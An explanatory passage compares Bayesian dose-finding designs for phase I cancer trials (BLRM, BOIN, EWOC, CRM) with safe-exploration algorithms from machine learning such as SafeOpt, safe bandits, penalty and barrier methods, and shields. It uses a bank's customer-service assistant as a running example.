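Here p is the DLT rate at dose x, and x_ref is a reference dose. The number c sets the risk at the reference dose, and the positive number b sets how fast the risk rises with dose. Neuenschwander, Branson and Gsponer introduced the design in 2008, arguing that the extra flexibility might let it describe the whole curve more accurately.

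Trials that use this model usually add a safety rule closely related to EWOC's. A dose is allowed only if there is less than a 25% probability that its DLT rate is too high, commonly defined as above 33%. If risk always rises with dose, a dose is above the MTD exactly when its DLT rate is above the target, so the rule would match EWOC's if the cut-off for "too high" were equal to the target. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes a trial of ceritinib, a lung cancer drug, in which the next patient got the largest dose that met the 25% limit.

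The limit is stricter than it sounds. Suppose one patient in six has had a DLT at some dose, which would let a 3+3 trial move to a higher dose. If the investigators looked only at those six patients and started from a uniform prior, the probability that the true DLT rate is above 33% would be 27%. That is over the limit, so they couldn't even treat another patient at the same dose. A real BLRM also uses the results from lower doses, which usually brings the probability down, but the example shows why the design is considered too cautious. Yang, Cheng and Lin, in *On the relative conservativeness of Bayesian logistic regression method*, note that researchers have criticised it as overly conservative and blamed the overdose rule.

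### Interval designs

Interval designs don't use the curve. The best known is the Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN. *Bayesian Optimal Interval Design* (Yuan, Hess and colleagues, 2016) describes it as nearly as simple to run as 3+3. Its only inputs are the numbers of patients and DLTs at the current dose. For a target DLT rate of 30%, the investigators raise the dose if the observed rate is 23.6% or less, lower it if the rate is about 35.9% or more, and otherwise keep the same dose.

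The boundaries come from comparing the target with two alternatives. By default, BOIN takes 60% of the target (here 18%) as clearly too low a rate and 140% of the target (42%) as clearly too high. Suppose y of n patients have had a DLT. The data fit a true rate of 18% exactly as well as one of 30% when

0.18^y × 0.82^(n − y) = 0.30^y × 0.70^(n − y)

Taking logarithms and solving for y/n gives

y/n = log(0.82 / 0.70) / log((0.30 × 0.82) / (0.18 × 0.70)) = 0.236

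Below that rate, 18% explains the results better and the dose should go up. The same calculation with 42% in place of 18% gives the upper boundary, 0.359. The number of patients cancels out, so the same two boundaries work for one patient or thirty, and investigators can print the whole decision table before the trial starts.

With three patients, BOIN moves up after no DLTs, stays after one and steps down after two or three, just as 3+3 does. If two of six patients have had a DLT, the dose counts as too high under 3+3, but a BOIN trial stays there, because 33% is close to the target, and treats more patients to find out whether the dose is too high.

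Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented trial of 30 patients. At dose 4, two of the first three patients have a DLT. A 3+3 trial would stop, with dose 3 selected. BOIN moves down to dose 3, where three more patients do well, then returns to dose 4 for the remaining patients. In total, 5 of the 17 patients treated at dose 4 have a DLT, or 29%, almost exactly the target. The example favors BOIN because Yuan and colleagues chose the outcomes. If dose 4 had been too toxic, returning to it would have harmed more people, though the boundaries would have sent the trial down again.

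BOIN's weakness is that it bases each move only on the results at the current dose. Ji warns that with small cohorts it can step down unexpectedly or repeatedly when a trial returns to the same dose, so protocols often include extra rules to limit switching back and forth. An older interval design, mTPI, had a worse flaw. With a 30% target, it would keep treating patients at a dose where three of six had already had a DLT, whereas BOIN would step down.

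Cohorts of three also work only because DLTs are common. Suppose the bank accepts one harm event per hundred direct answers and applies the same kind of rule after 50 customers. If nobody has been harmed, the observed rate is zero and the assistant gets more freedom. But with a uniform prior, there is a 60% probability that the true rate is above 1%. After three patients without a DLT, the probability that the true DLT rate is above a 30% target is only 24%. The bank would need 141 customers without a harm event to bring its own probability down to 24%.

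### Removing a dose for good

Stepping down is temporary, and a trial can come back to the dose later. BOIN therefore has a separate rule for closing a dose permanently. MD Anderson's *Overdose Control*, a note from the cancer centre where statisticians developed the design, recommends removing a dose when

P(p > θ | data) > 0.95

Suppose the target DLT rate is 30% and the investigators start from a uniform prior. If all three of the first three patients have a DLT, the probability that the true rate is above the target is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 0.99, and the investigators drop that dose and every higher one. If two of the three have a DLT, the probability is 1 − (4 × 0.3³ − 3 × 0.3⁴), or about 0.92. The investigators then keep the dose as an option but give the next cohort a lower one.

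| Patients at the dose | Move up if DLTs are at most | Step down if DLTs are at least | Remove the dose if DLTs are at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 12 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The rule is slow to close a harmful dose. If a dose harms 60% of patients, the chance that all of the first three have a DLT is only 22%. After the four DLTs in nine patients at the highest fimepinostat dose, BOIN would have stepped down, as the investigators did, but would have closed the dose only after a fifth DLT.

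If the lowest dose fails the test, the trial stops because there is no lower dose to try. MD Anderson lets investigators lower the cut-off for that dose by up to 0.1. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.90 would end a trial after two DLTs in the first three patients. That would protect people from a starting dose that is too toxic, but it would also end about one in five trials whose lowest dose was exactly on target.

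### One set of results, five recommendations

The documentation of trialr, a free statistics package, includes the unfinished trial that Neuenschwander and colleagues used to argue for their model. The trial had 15 dose levels and a target of 30%. Fifteen patients had taken levels 1 to 4 (doses of 1, 2.5, 5 and 10), and none had a DLT. The investigators then jumped to level 7, a dose of 25, and both patients who took it had a DLT.

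The table gives the next dose under each method. The CRM and logistic estimates come from the package's output, and the EWOC result comes from adding up the output's probabilities for the lower doses.

| Method | Basis for the choice | Next level | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRM, investigators' skeleton | Estimated DLT rate of 34% at level 9 | 9 | 40 |
| CRM, better-spaced skeleton | Estimated DLT rate of 28% at level 6 | 6 | 20 |
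| Logistic model, closest to target | Estimated DLT rate of 33% at level 7 | 7 | 25 |
| Logistic model, EWOC with α = 0.25 | 13% chance that the MTD is below level 5, 30% that it is below level 6 | 5 | 15 |
| BOIN | Observed DLT rate of 100% at level 7 | 6 | 20 |

With the original skeleton, CRM would raise the dose by 60% after both patients at level 7 had DLTs. The arithmetic is correct, but the skeleton is very poor. It put the DLT rate at 2.5% for level 4 and 5% for level 7. An exponent of about 0.23 would raise the rate at level 7 to 50%, but it would also raise the rate at level 4 to 43%. None of the four patients at level 4 had a DLT, and neither did any of the eleven at lower levels. The model can't fit both results, so its estimate for level 7 is 17%, which implies that the two DLTs were mostly bad luck.

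The better skeleton put level 4 at 20% and level 7 at 50% from the start, so the same results no longer conflict. The trialr documentation says, fairly, that this case has become a textbook example of how not to choose a skeleton. But the original investigators chose the worse skeleton, and the method gave them no warning before the DLTs occurred.

The two logistic rows use the same model and data, but one ends up at 25 and the other at 15, only because their rules treat the risk of an overdose differently. BOIN does not use the results from the fifteen patients at the lower doses, but it still gives a sensible answer, because two DLTs in two patients is enough reason to go down whatever happened earlier. It would also never have reached level 7 this way, since it moves one level at a time.

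### What simulations have found

Researchers compare designs by simulation because nobody knows the true MTD in a real trial. They invent sets of true DLT rates, run thousands of simulated trials, and count how often each design finds the right dose and how many patients it overdoses.

Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, report that CRM finds the MTD more accurately than 3+3 in such studies and treats more people at or near it. Yuan and colleagues tested BOIN on 16 sets of DLT rates for each of four targets, simulating 10,000 trials per set with five doses and 30 patients. When 3+3 stopped early, they gave the remaining patients the dose it had chosen, to keep the number of patients about the same across designs. BOIN was more likely than 3+3 to choose the MTD and had a substantially lower risk of overdosing patients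 than mTPI.

Comparisons between CRM and EWOC mostly show a trade-off. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe simulations by Chu, Lin and Shih in which several versions of CRM generally settled on the right dose faster than EWOC with a fixed α, while EWOC gave fewer patients a dose above the MTD. A hybrid in which α rises during the trial kept much of both advantages. In *Accuracy, safety, and reliability of novel phase I trial designs* (2018), Zhou, Yuan and Nie found that CRM identified the MTD more accurately than EWOC and BLRM, and they considered the latter two safe but excessively conservative. They advised against letting CRM skip doses, because skipping exposed many more patients to overdoses for little gain in accuracy. BOIN, which Yuan helped to invent, did about as well as CRM in their results.

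The case for EWOC starts with the possible benefit to patients. Rogatko and colleagues cite a review of 460 phase I cancer trials in which 10.6% of the patients assessed responded to treatment. For people who have run out of standard treatments, that is a real chance, and too low a dose may waste it. They compared EWOC, with α set at 0.25, to accelerated titration in simulations of nine scenarios with 1,000 trials each. In every scenario, EWOC treated a larger share of patients within 15% of the true MTD. It also kept the DLT rate on target when the true MTD was very low, whereas accelerated titration could harm nearly half of its patients in that case.

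This is good evidence that EWOC beats accelerated titration, but it doesn't refute Zhou, Yuan and Nie, who compared EWOC with CRM. The sample sizes also differed, with 30 patients in every EWOC trial and about 5 to 52 in the accelerated titration trials. The main results came from patients whose DLT rates followed the same kind of curve that EWOC assumes, though the researchers also tried four other curves.

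An average over 1,000 trials can hide a lot of variation between them, which matters because a drug usually gets only one trial. In *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, Oron and Hoff (2012) found that the results of CRM, EWOC and similar designs vary a great deal from one run to the next in trials of realistic size. They also warn that a design settling on a dose doesn't show that the dose is the MTD. If a dose has a true DLT rate of 15%, two or more of its first three patients will have a DLT about 6% of the time. The estimated DLT rates for that dose and all higher doses then rise, the trial moves to lower doses, and it may collect too little data at the higher doses to correct the overestimate.

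### What the FDA has objected to and accepted

The model-based proposal that the FDA turned down in June 2012 was an EWOC trial of OVI-117, a drug for advanced solid tumours. The investigators wanted to treat one patient at a time and to choose any dose from 130 to 3,500 milligrams per square metre. In comments that Rogatko and colleagues reproduce, the agency asked them to state the amount of drug at each dose level in the protocol, and to adopt the cohort sizes and step limits of accelerated titration. If a third or more of the patients at a dose had a DLT, the agency told them, "do not escalate the dose even if the model recommends it".

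Rogatko and colleagues were understandably frustrated. The FDA had approved earlier EWOC trials with a continuous range of doses and one patient per dose, and the researchers had published proofs and simulations to support the method.

But the step limits protect against a wrong model, which EWOC's proofs don't cover. In the trial from the trialr documentation, the jump from 10 to 25 was a 150% increase, so the FDA's limit on doubling would have prevented it. The rule about a third of patients would have stopped CRM from going up to 40 after two DLTs in two patients. Neither limit depends on a curve being right. The agency could have asked for them in addition to EWOC, and the trial would have kept a better method for choosing doses within the limits.

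The FDA's position now looks more open. On 12 January 2026 it announced new guidance in draft form, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The draft is mainly about trials meant to show that a drug is safe and effective, and it gives dose-finding a single paragraph. That paragraph lists CRM, BLRM, BOIN and two versions of mTPI as designs for finding the MTD. It doesn't name EWOC, but it cites Tighiouart and Rogatko's review. According to the paragraph, such designs aim to reach the MTD sooner, choose better doses, and allow more flexible cohort sizes and timing.

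The draft isn't binding and doesn't rank the designs. Ji, who helped to develop mTPI, thinks its central message is that sponsors have to justify a Bayesian design, even though they are allowed to use one. For Bayesian trials in general, the FDA wants sponsors to fix and defend their starting assumptions in advance, and to run simulations across the plausible range, including pessimistic cases. The FDA also notes that starting assumptions matter more in small trials. A pessimistic simulation would probably have revealed the bad skeleton before anyone took level 7.

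In the same paragraph, the FDA questions whether the MTD is the right dose to look for. With older chemotherapy, a higher dose usually killed more of the tumour, so it made sense to give as much as patients could tolerate. Modern targeted drugs, such as kinase inhibitors and antibodies, may work just as well at a lower dose. For these drugs, the FDA suggests that other ways of choosing a dose may be more appropriate, and cites Bayesian designs that weigh benefit as well as harm.

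## How safe-exploration algorithms restrict what they try

EWOC allows a fixed chance that the next patient's dose is too high. Most safe-exploration algorithms from computer science are designed to keep the chance of exceeding the limit close to zero over the whole process. They forbid an option until the data show that it is almost certainly within the limit. The options currently allowed make up the admissible set. Most algorithms build this set by estimating a range for the harm from each option and allowing only the options for which the pessimistic end of the range is within the limit. As data arrive, the ranges narrow and the set grows.

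Suppose the bank lets its assistant grant postponements of 5, 10, 15 or 20 days. A harm event occurs when a customer misses the postponed payment, and the bank accepts a harm rate of at most 10%. Staff have granted five-day postponements for years, so the bank knows that option is safe. It also assumes that each extra day adds at most half a percentage point to the rate.

| Results | Estimated rate | Pessimistic end | Extra days the bank can be sure of | Longest option allowed |
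|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 150 missed at 5 days | 4% ± 3 | 7% | 6 | 10 days |
| 24 of 600 missed at 5 days | 4% ± 1.6 | 5.6% | 8 | 10 days |
| 23 of 460 missed at 10 days | 5% ± 2 | 7% | 6 | 15 days |

After 150 customers, the rate at five days could be as high as 7%, which is three points below the limit. At half a point per day, that leaves room for six more days, so ten days is allowed and fifteen is not. Quadrupling the number of customers at five days doesn't change this, but trying ten days does, because evidence from the edge of the admissible set applies to values further out than evidence from the middle does.

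The table uses ordinary 95% margins, which are meant for a single look at the data. An algorithm that checks the data thousands of times has thousands of chances to be wrong, so it needs wider margins and more customers.

### SafeOpt

The best-known algorithm of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, proposed for problems such as choosing a therapy without causing pain. Each option has an unknown average score. The algorithm looks for the highest score and must never choose an option whose score is below a threshold, h. It relies on smoothness, meaning that similar options have similar scores. If ℓ(x) is the pessimistic estimate for a tested option x, and scores change by at most L per unit of distance, then a new option x′ is admissible when

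ℓ(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

This is the bank's calculation with the sign reversed, because here a low score is the danger.

SafeOpt then chooses among the admissible options that might be the best and those at the edge of the set that might make new options admissible. It tries the one whose score is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that always takes the admissible option with the highest plausible score. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it skipped mediocre options near the boundary, even when much better options lay beyond it.

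SafeOpt comes with a proof that, with high probability, it never makes an unsafe choice and eventually finds an option close to the best one it can reach, which may not be the best overall. Suppose a 15-day postponement is unsafe because it falls just before most customers are paid, while a 20-day one is safe because it falls just after. SafeOpt can't get past the unsafe option, so it may never find the safe one beyond it.

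The tests used recorded data. In one, the algorithms recommended films that people had already rated, and any rating below the overall average counted as unsafe. For a user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt began with *The Empire Strikes Back*, and its first four suggestions were all safe. The fourth suggestion from an algorithm with no safety rule was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold. The other test used muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt made unsafe choices very rarely in both tests, but the rat test favoured it because the researchers had fitted its smoothness assumptions to data from 351 stimulations, which nobody would have before the first test of a new therapy.

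### Safe linear bandits

Linear bandits rest on a stronger assumption. Each option is a list of numbers, such as the doses of two drugs, and its average harm is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights are unknown, but every result helps to estimate them, so a test of one option gives information about even more distant options. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) adds a linear safety limit that the algorithm must respect in every round with high probability, even though it doesn't know at the start which options are safe.

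Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, start from one option known to be safe and combine it with exploratory ones. Linearity is what makes a blend predictable. Suppose the safe option has a harm rate of 2%, the limit is 5%, and no option can have a rate above 20%. If a blend moves a share ρ of the way from the safe option towards an untried one, its harm rate is at most

(1 − ρ) × 2% + ρ × 20%

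This stays within 5% as long as ρ is at most one sixth. The algorithm can therefore move a sixth of the way toward any option without knowing anything about that option. Results from these small moves improve the estimates, so later moves can be larger. A related approach, in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020), requires each choice to earn at least a set fraction of what an existing policy is expected to earn.

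Blending works for doses and other adjustable settings, but not for a choice between two answers to a customer, since there may be no answer one sixth of the way from one to the other.

### The cost of finding the limit

SafeBAI, an algorithm by Wang and colleagues for comparing several drugs, looks for the drug that would work best at its own highest safe dose. In the version where effect and harm are both proportional to dose, it works in rounds. In each round, it tests each drug at the highest dose that the data have shown to be safe, halves the margin of error, and raises the dose if the new estimate allows it. It drops a drug once the largest effect that drug could safely have is smaller than the effect another drug has already been shown to have.

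Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which is a number of patients that no reliable method can do without on average. Let θ be a drug's effect per unit of dose, μ its harm per unit, and Δ the gap between its best safe effect and that of the best drug. An asterisk marks the best drug, and δ is the accepted chance of naming the wrong one. Then

average number of patients ≥ ⅔ × log(1 / 2.4δ) × Σ [1 + (θ\*/μ\*)² + (θ/μ)²] / Δ²

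where the sum runs over all the drugs except the best. The 1 in the brackets is the usual cost of telling two options apart. The other two terms are the cost of finding out where the safety limits are.

In one of their simulated examples, the harm limit is 1. The best drug has an effect of 1 and a harm of 1 per unit, so its best safe effect is 1. Another drug has an effect of 0.9 and a harm of 1.5 per unit, so patients can take only two thirds of a unit, and its best safe effect is 0.6. The bracket comes to 1 + 1 + 0.36 = 2.36. With δ at 5%, ruling out the second drug takes at least 21 patients on average, compared with 9 without the safety terms.

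A drug can be best because it works better per milligram or because it is easier to tolerate, and investigators need the extra patients to measure both. Cautious escalation is not the cause, since the bound applies even to a method that may use any safe dose from the first patient. SafeBAI comes close to the bound when the drugs are hard to tell apart, but its guarantee includes a term that grows as 1/γ⁸, where γ is the harm limit. At a limit of 0.30, that term is about 15,000 per drug, before any constants.

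If harm rises with dose but not in proportion to it, results from safe doses can't show where the limit is, because harm might stay flat over a wide range of doses. Wang and colleagues therefore let the algorithm exceed the limit by a small amount, chosen in advance, so that it can rule out weaker drugs. A developer who wants no violations would have to set the working limit below the true one.

In their simulations of this version, SafeBAI needed about half as many tests as SafeOpt, and neither used an unsafe dose. SafeOpt wasted tests on finding the exact limits of drugs that were already clearly worse. The comparison was easy, though, because at the safety limit the best drug had an effect of about 0.5 and the others had almost none.

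### Limits on single outcomes

The algorithms described so far limit average harm. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a DLT, the average is the probability of the outcome, which fully describes the risk. When harm varies in size, the same average can cover very different risks. If the bank limits the average loss to 10 euros per customer, everyone could lose 10 euros, or one customer in a thousand could lose 10,000.

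Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, published an algorithm in August that limits the harm each person actually suffers. If C_t is the cost to person t, τ is the limit and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it, the condition is

P(C_t ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

In their model, a larger dose raises the average cost and also makes the cost less predictable. The algorithm sees some facts about each patient, such as blood pressure and kidney function, and chooses a dose between zero and one. A known curve, g, converts the dose into an effective dose, which multiplies both the patient's average cost at full dose, c, and the random variation around it. A dose meets the condition if

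g(dose) × (c + κ × √(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ

where κ measures the size of the random variation.

Suppose τ is 0.5, a patient's average cost at full dose is also 0.5, and κ is 0.2. A limit on the average would allow the full dose, but half of such patients would exceed 0.5 if the variation is symmetric. With δ at 1%, the square root is about 3.03, so the second term in the brackets is 0.61. The largest effective dose is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.61), or 45% of the full one. The formula is cautious because it has to cover many kinds of variation. If the variation follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance of exceeding the limit at that dose is only about 0.1%.

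Before the first patient, c is unknown. Many algorithms solve this by assuming a known safe dose, but Dragazis and Pacchiano assume a known worst case. A dose of zero has zero cost, and if no patient's average cost can be above 1, any effective dose up to 0.5 / (1 + 0.61), or 31%, meets the condition. This range is the initial safe interval. As results accumulate, the algorithm replaces the worst case with the pessimistic end of its estimate for patients like the present one. If that value falls from 1 towards 0.5, the ceiling rises from 31% towards 45%. The algorithm uses the optimistic end of its estimate of the treatment's benefit, so it keeps exploring promising doses up to the ceiling.

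Regret provably grows roughly as d√T, where d is the number of facts about each patient and T is the number of patients. If d is 10 and the constants are ignored, total regret is about 1,000 after 10,000 patients and 10,000 after a million, so the average loss per patient falls from 0.1 to 0.01. For a trial of 30 patients the formula gives 55, which is uninformative if no patient can lose more than 1, because total regret then cannot exceed 30.

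Dragazis and Pacchiano tested their algorithm with ten different limits, and it exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds. An algorithm that limited only the average exceeded it in 24% of rounds at the strictest limit and 13% at the loosest. At those rates, 10,000 people would experience 2 violations under the first algorithm and between 1,300 and 2,400 under the second. Dragazis and Pacchiano acknowledge that the two algorithms enforced different rules, so the result mainly shows how many violations a limit on the average can allow. They also measured their algorithm's regret on battery data, with electric current as the dose and temperature as the cost. They have not yet tested it on patients.

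### Why penalties allow violations during training

One choice often affects the next situation, but bandit models assume it doesn't. If the bank's assistant grants a long postponement today, the customer owes more next month and may ask again. Researchers model such problems as a Markov decision process, in which each action brings a reward and moves the system into a new state. A constrained Markov decision process also assigns each action an amount of harm, and it requires the policy, the rule for choosing actions, to keep the expected total harm within a limit, d.

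The usual way to enforce the limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

The multiplier λ sets how heavily the algorithm penalizes harm, and the algorithm adjusts it during training. After each round, the algorithm adds to λ a fraction α of the latest harm minus the limit, so λ rises when harm is above the limit and falls when it is below. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), such methods dominate safe reinforcement learning that doesn't build a model of its surroundings. They are popular partly because they need only small changes to existing training code, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

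The penalty rises only after the assistant has exceeded the limit. Suppose the bank allows 5 missed payments per thousand conversations, and the assistant's rate is 15 minus the penalty. The penalty starts at zero and needs to reach 10. With α at one half, the rates in successive rounds are 15, 10, 7.5 and 6.25. They keep approaching 5 without reaching it, so every round exceeds the limit.

The total excess is easy to calculate. Since the price is α times the sum of past excesses, the sum has to reach

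(final price − starting price) / α

which is 10 / 0.5, or 20 missed payments above the limit if each round has a thousand conversations. The bank could avoid this by starting with a price of 10, but it doesn't know the right price beforehand, and one that is far too high would make the assistant refuse to help anyone. It could also choose a larger α. But if the assistant takes a few rounds to respond to a new price, the price will overshoot. The assistant then becomes too cautious, the price drops, and the violations come back.

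*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in two simulated driving tasks. With the ordinary multiplier, four learning algorithms were over the limit for 55% to 81% of training. The paper's own method estimates disturbances as they happen and corrects the multiplier sooner, which lowered the range to 29% to 71%. It also starts with a looser limit and tightens it gradually, so it allows some early violations by design.

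Penalties can work well after the early phase. *MC-CPO* (2026) describes a simulated tutoring system in which a multiplier method brought violations close to zero after some initial trouble, while training without a constraint led to violations in nearly every episode. A third version trained without a constraint and filtered the system's actions only during evaluation, so it behaved just as badly during training as the version with no filter. That would be tolerable in a simulator, but in online learning the training episodes are real conversations with customers.

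### Keeping every version within the limit

In safe exploration, every intermediate policy has to be safe, as well as the final one (*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, 2026). In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply this standard to language models that learn from people's judgments. Their method tests slightly altered versions of the model to see which changes help, and these versions also have to be safe.

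One method uses a barrier instead of a penalty, so that training pushes the model away from the safety limit before the model crosses it. The training objective includes the logarithm of the safety margin, which is the model's average harmlessness minus the minimum allowed. As the margin approaches zero, the logarithm falls toward negative infinity. The push away from the limit is proportional to one divided by the margin, so it is ten times as strong at a margin of 0.05 as at 0.5. The method uses the low end of the margin's estimated range and restricts each update so that it uses up at most half the margin.

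In a small artificial problem, a multiplier method broke a limit in 67% of the versions it produced during training when feedback was fairly reliable and 69% when it was noisy, while the barrier method never broke it. The researchers then trained a language model with three billion parameters, adjusting only eight parameters they had added. The multiplier method was over the limit in 43.5% of versions and the barrier method in none. But the safer barrier method improved helpfulness less, raising the score from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the multiplier method.

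This result is the closest of these to a deployed assistant, but its limit applies to average harmlessness over many prompts, so a version that passes can still give some people harmful answers. The method also needs a huge amount of feedback, about 157 million judgments for 300 rounds with the settings in the language model test. The test used simulated judgments, but a company would have to collect its own from people or from another model it trusted.

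Other recent methods accept some violations but restrict when they happen. The algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) may use unsafe policies while it estimates the constraints, but with high probability it uses only safe ones afterwards. The total violation can't exceed the length of the estimation phase times the largest possible violation per episode, however long the system then runs. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) aims for no violations but requires only part of the possible safety improvement at each update, which leaves room to get better at the task. In theory, the idealised method ends with a policy that causes no violations, but it can start with an unsafe one.

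### Shields and fallbacks

A shield restricts the system more directly. It lists the permitted actions for every state and intervenes only when the system chooses something else. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces a forbidden action with the permitted one that the system rates highest. The bank could use a shield to stop its assistant from promising a postponement to a customer who is already two months behind, regardless of what the assistant has learned.

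*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that computes the permitted actions once, before training, and restricts the agent to them at every step. In a grid world where an agent could slip into lava, shielded agents had few accidents and earned high rewards early. An unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it had accidents throughout training.

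A shield can block dangerous actions only if someone knows which actions are dangerous. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, a shield's guarantee is only as good as the simplified model of the world behind it. A system can learn the shield from experience, but then it has to collect data about actions that the current shield forbids, which raises the problem of safe exploration again.

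Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, replace the list with a running total. Their algorithm, SOOPER, needs a cautious fallback policy that is already known to be safe. Before each action, it adds the safety penalties so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of those that would follow if it took the action and then switched to the fallback. If the sum is below the allowed limit, it takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback.

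If the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6 and the pessimistic estimate of future cost is 3, the sum is 9 and the action is allowed. If the cost so far is 7.5, the sum is 10.5 and the fallback takes over, although 2.5 of the budget remains. The bank's fallback would be to pass the customer to staff.

SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout training in all five simulated tasks where the physics differed from what the fallback policy had trained on. The researchers then ran it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. Over five runs, it roughly doubled the original policy's reward without breaking the safety limit. The theory assumes that the system can be reset after each attempt, which is possible with a car but not with a customer who has missed a payment.

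### What the guarantees assume

| Method | What it limits | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Average outcome of every option tried | A known safe option and a known limit on how fast outcomes change between options |
| Safe linear bandits | Average harm or reward in every round | Outcomes are a weighted sum of known features |
| SafeBAI | Average harm at every dose tried | A safe dose of each drug, and harm that is proportional to dose or has a known maximum slope |
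| Realized-cost algorithm | Chance that each person's cost exceeds the limit | A known dose-response curve and known bounds on average cost and random variation |
| Penalty multiplier | Average cost, usually only after training has settled | Early violations are acceptable |
| Log barrier | Average harm of every version tried | A safe first version, reliable feedback and known limits on how fast harm can change |
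| SOOPER | Expected cost in every episode | A safe fallback and a model whose margins of error include the truth |
| Shield | Use of forbidden actions | A correct account of which actions are dangerous |

A guarantee of safety "with high probability" accounts for bad luck in the data but not for a false assumption. In the bank's example, suppose the bank assumes that each day beyond the tenth adds half a point to the rate of missed payments, but each day actually adds two points. If the rate at ten days is 5%, the rate at fifteen days is 15%, yet the calculation will still allow fifteen days, however many customers the bank has observed at ten.

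EWOC depends on assumptions too, but it restricts overdoses differently. With α at 0.25, it can be expected to overdose about a quarter of the patients in a trial. Under a high-probability ban with δ at 5%, nobody gets a dose above the limit in at least 95% of trials. α is a posterior probability, whereas δ is the maximum rate at which the procedure would fail if the truth were fixed and the trial were repeated many times, and it has to hold for every truth the assumptions allow.

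EWOC could act like a ban if α were small enough. To keep the chance of any overdose among 30 patients below 5%, without assuming anything about how the patients' risks are related, α would have to be about 0.05 / 30, or 0.0017. In the Fox Chase trial, an α of 0.25 would have allowed a first dose of 195 milligrams per square metre. An α of 0.0017 would have allowed only 61, and a trial of 30 patients might never get far above the minimum dose of 60.

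*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a version of SafeOpt that allows safety violations up to a chosen rate and falls back on standard care when it can't find an option that qualifies. Raising the tolerated rate led to better results and less use of the fallback. But that rate also has to cover errors in the estimates. If it is 5% and the rule relies on four estimated quantities, each with a 1% chance of error, only 1% is left for exploration.

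## Bandit algorithms tested on dose-finding problems

A few research groups have tested bandit algorithms on simulated early-phase trials, usually alongside designs such as 3+3, CRM or BOIN. They first had to change the algorithms, which are normally designed to find the option with the highest average, because a phase I trial is meant to find the dose whose DLT rate is closest to a target. Many bandit algorithms also use a method called optimism, which assigns each option the highest value the data allow and then selects the option with the highest assigned value. Aziz and colleagues point out that this method doesn't carry over to dose-finding. After a few patients, the plausible ranges for several doses will all include a target such as 30%, and there is no basis for calling one of those ranges the most promising.

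### Thompson sampling for the MTD

Aziz and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that only needs a definition of the right option. It picks each patient's dose at random, giving each dose a chance equal to the posterior probability that it is the MTD. In the earlier CRM example, after three patients without a DLT, those probabilities were 10.8% for dose 1, 32.7% for dose 3 and 56.5% for dose 4. Under Thompson sampling, the next patient would therefore probably get dose 4, as under CRM, but might get dose 1.

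The simplest version assumes no curve and learns about each dose separately. Aziz and colleagues prove a limit on how often it chooses wrongly. If the MTD's DLT rate is exactly θ, then among n patients, the expected number who get some other dose with DLT rate p is at most about

log(n) / [p × log(p/θ) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − θ))]

plus a constant. For a dose with a 45% DLT rate and a target of 30%, the denominator is about 0.05. With 30 patients, the formula gives 68, which is more than the number of patients in the trial. With a million people it gives 277. A bound that is useless for a phase I trial could therefore be worth having for a popular AI system, though Aziz and colleagues warn that the constant may be large. They also say that their bound on the chance of recommending the wrong dose is uninformative until the number of patients is very large.

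The researchers simulated 2,000 trials in each of nine scenarios. Each trial had six doses, a 30% target and 36 patients in cohorts of three. They tested the simplest version of Thompson sampling, a version with a logistic curve, and two restricted forms of the logistic version. One restricted form stays close to the dose CRM would choose. The other chooses from an admissible set, which rules out skipping an untried dose and excludes any dose with more than an 80% probability of being above the MTD. The table gives averages over the nine scenarios, taking the MTD as the dose closest to the 30% target.

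| Design | Right dose chosen | Patients at the MTD | Patients above the MTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 33% | not reported | not reported |
| CRM | 56% | 38% | 27% |
| Thompson sampling, no curve | 26% | 19% | 38% |
| Thompson sampling, logistic curve | 55% | 30% | 30% |
| Same, kept close to CRM's choice | 57% | 38% | 24% |
| Same, with an admissible set | 54% | 33% | 16% |

The version with the proof did worst. It had to learn about each of the six doses separately, and 36 patients weren't enough for that, so it chose the right dose only somewhat more often than a random guess would. The version with the admissible set treated about six patients per trial above the MTD, compared with about ten under CRM, and was only two percentage points less accurate.

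The version with the admissible set shifts some risk to later patients. It recommended a dose above the MTD in 30% of trials, compared with 26% for CRM, and in one scenario the figures were 39% and 27%. The recommendation comes from the fitted curve, so the recommended dose can be a high one that few or no patients have taken. A trial that gives fewer patients high doses also collects less evidence against recommending those doses.

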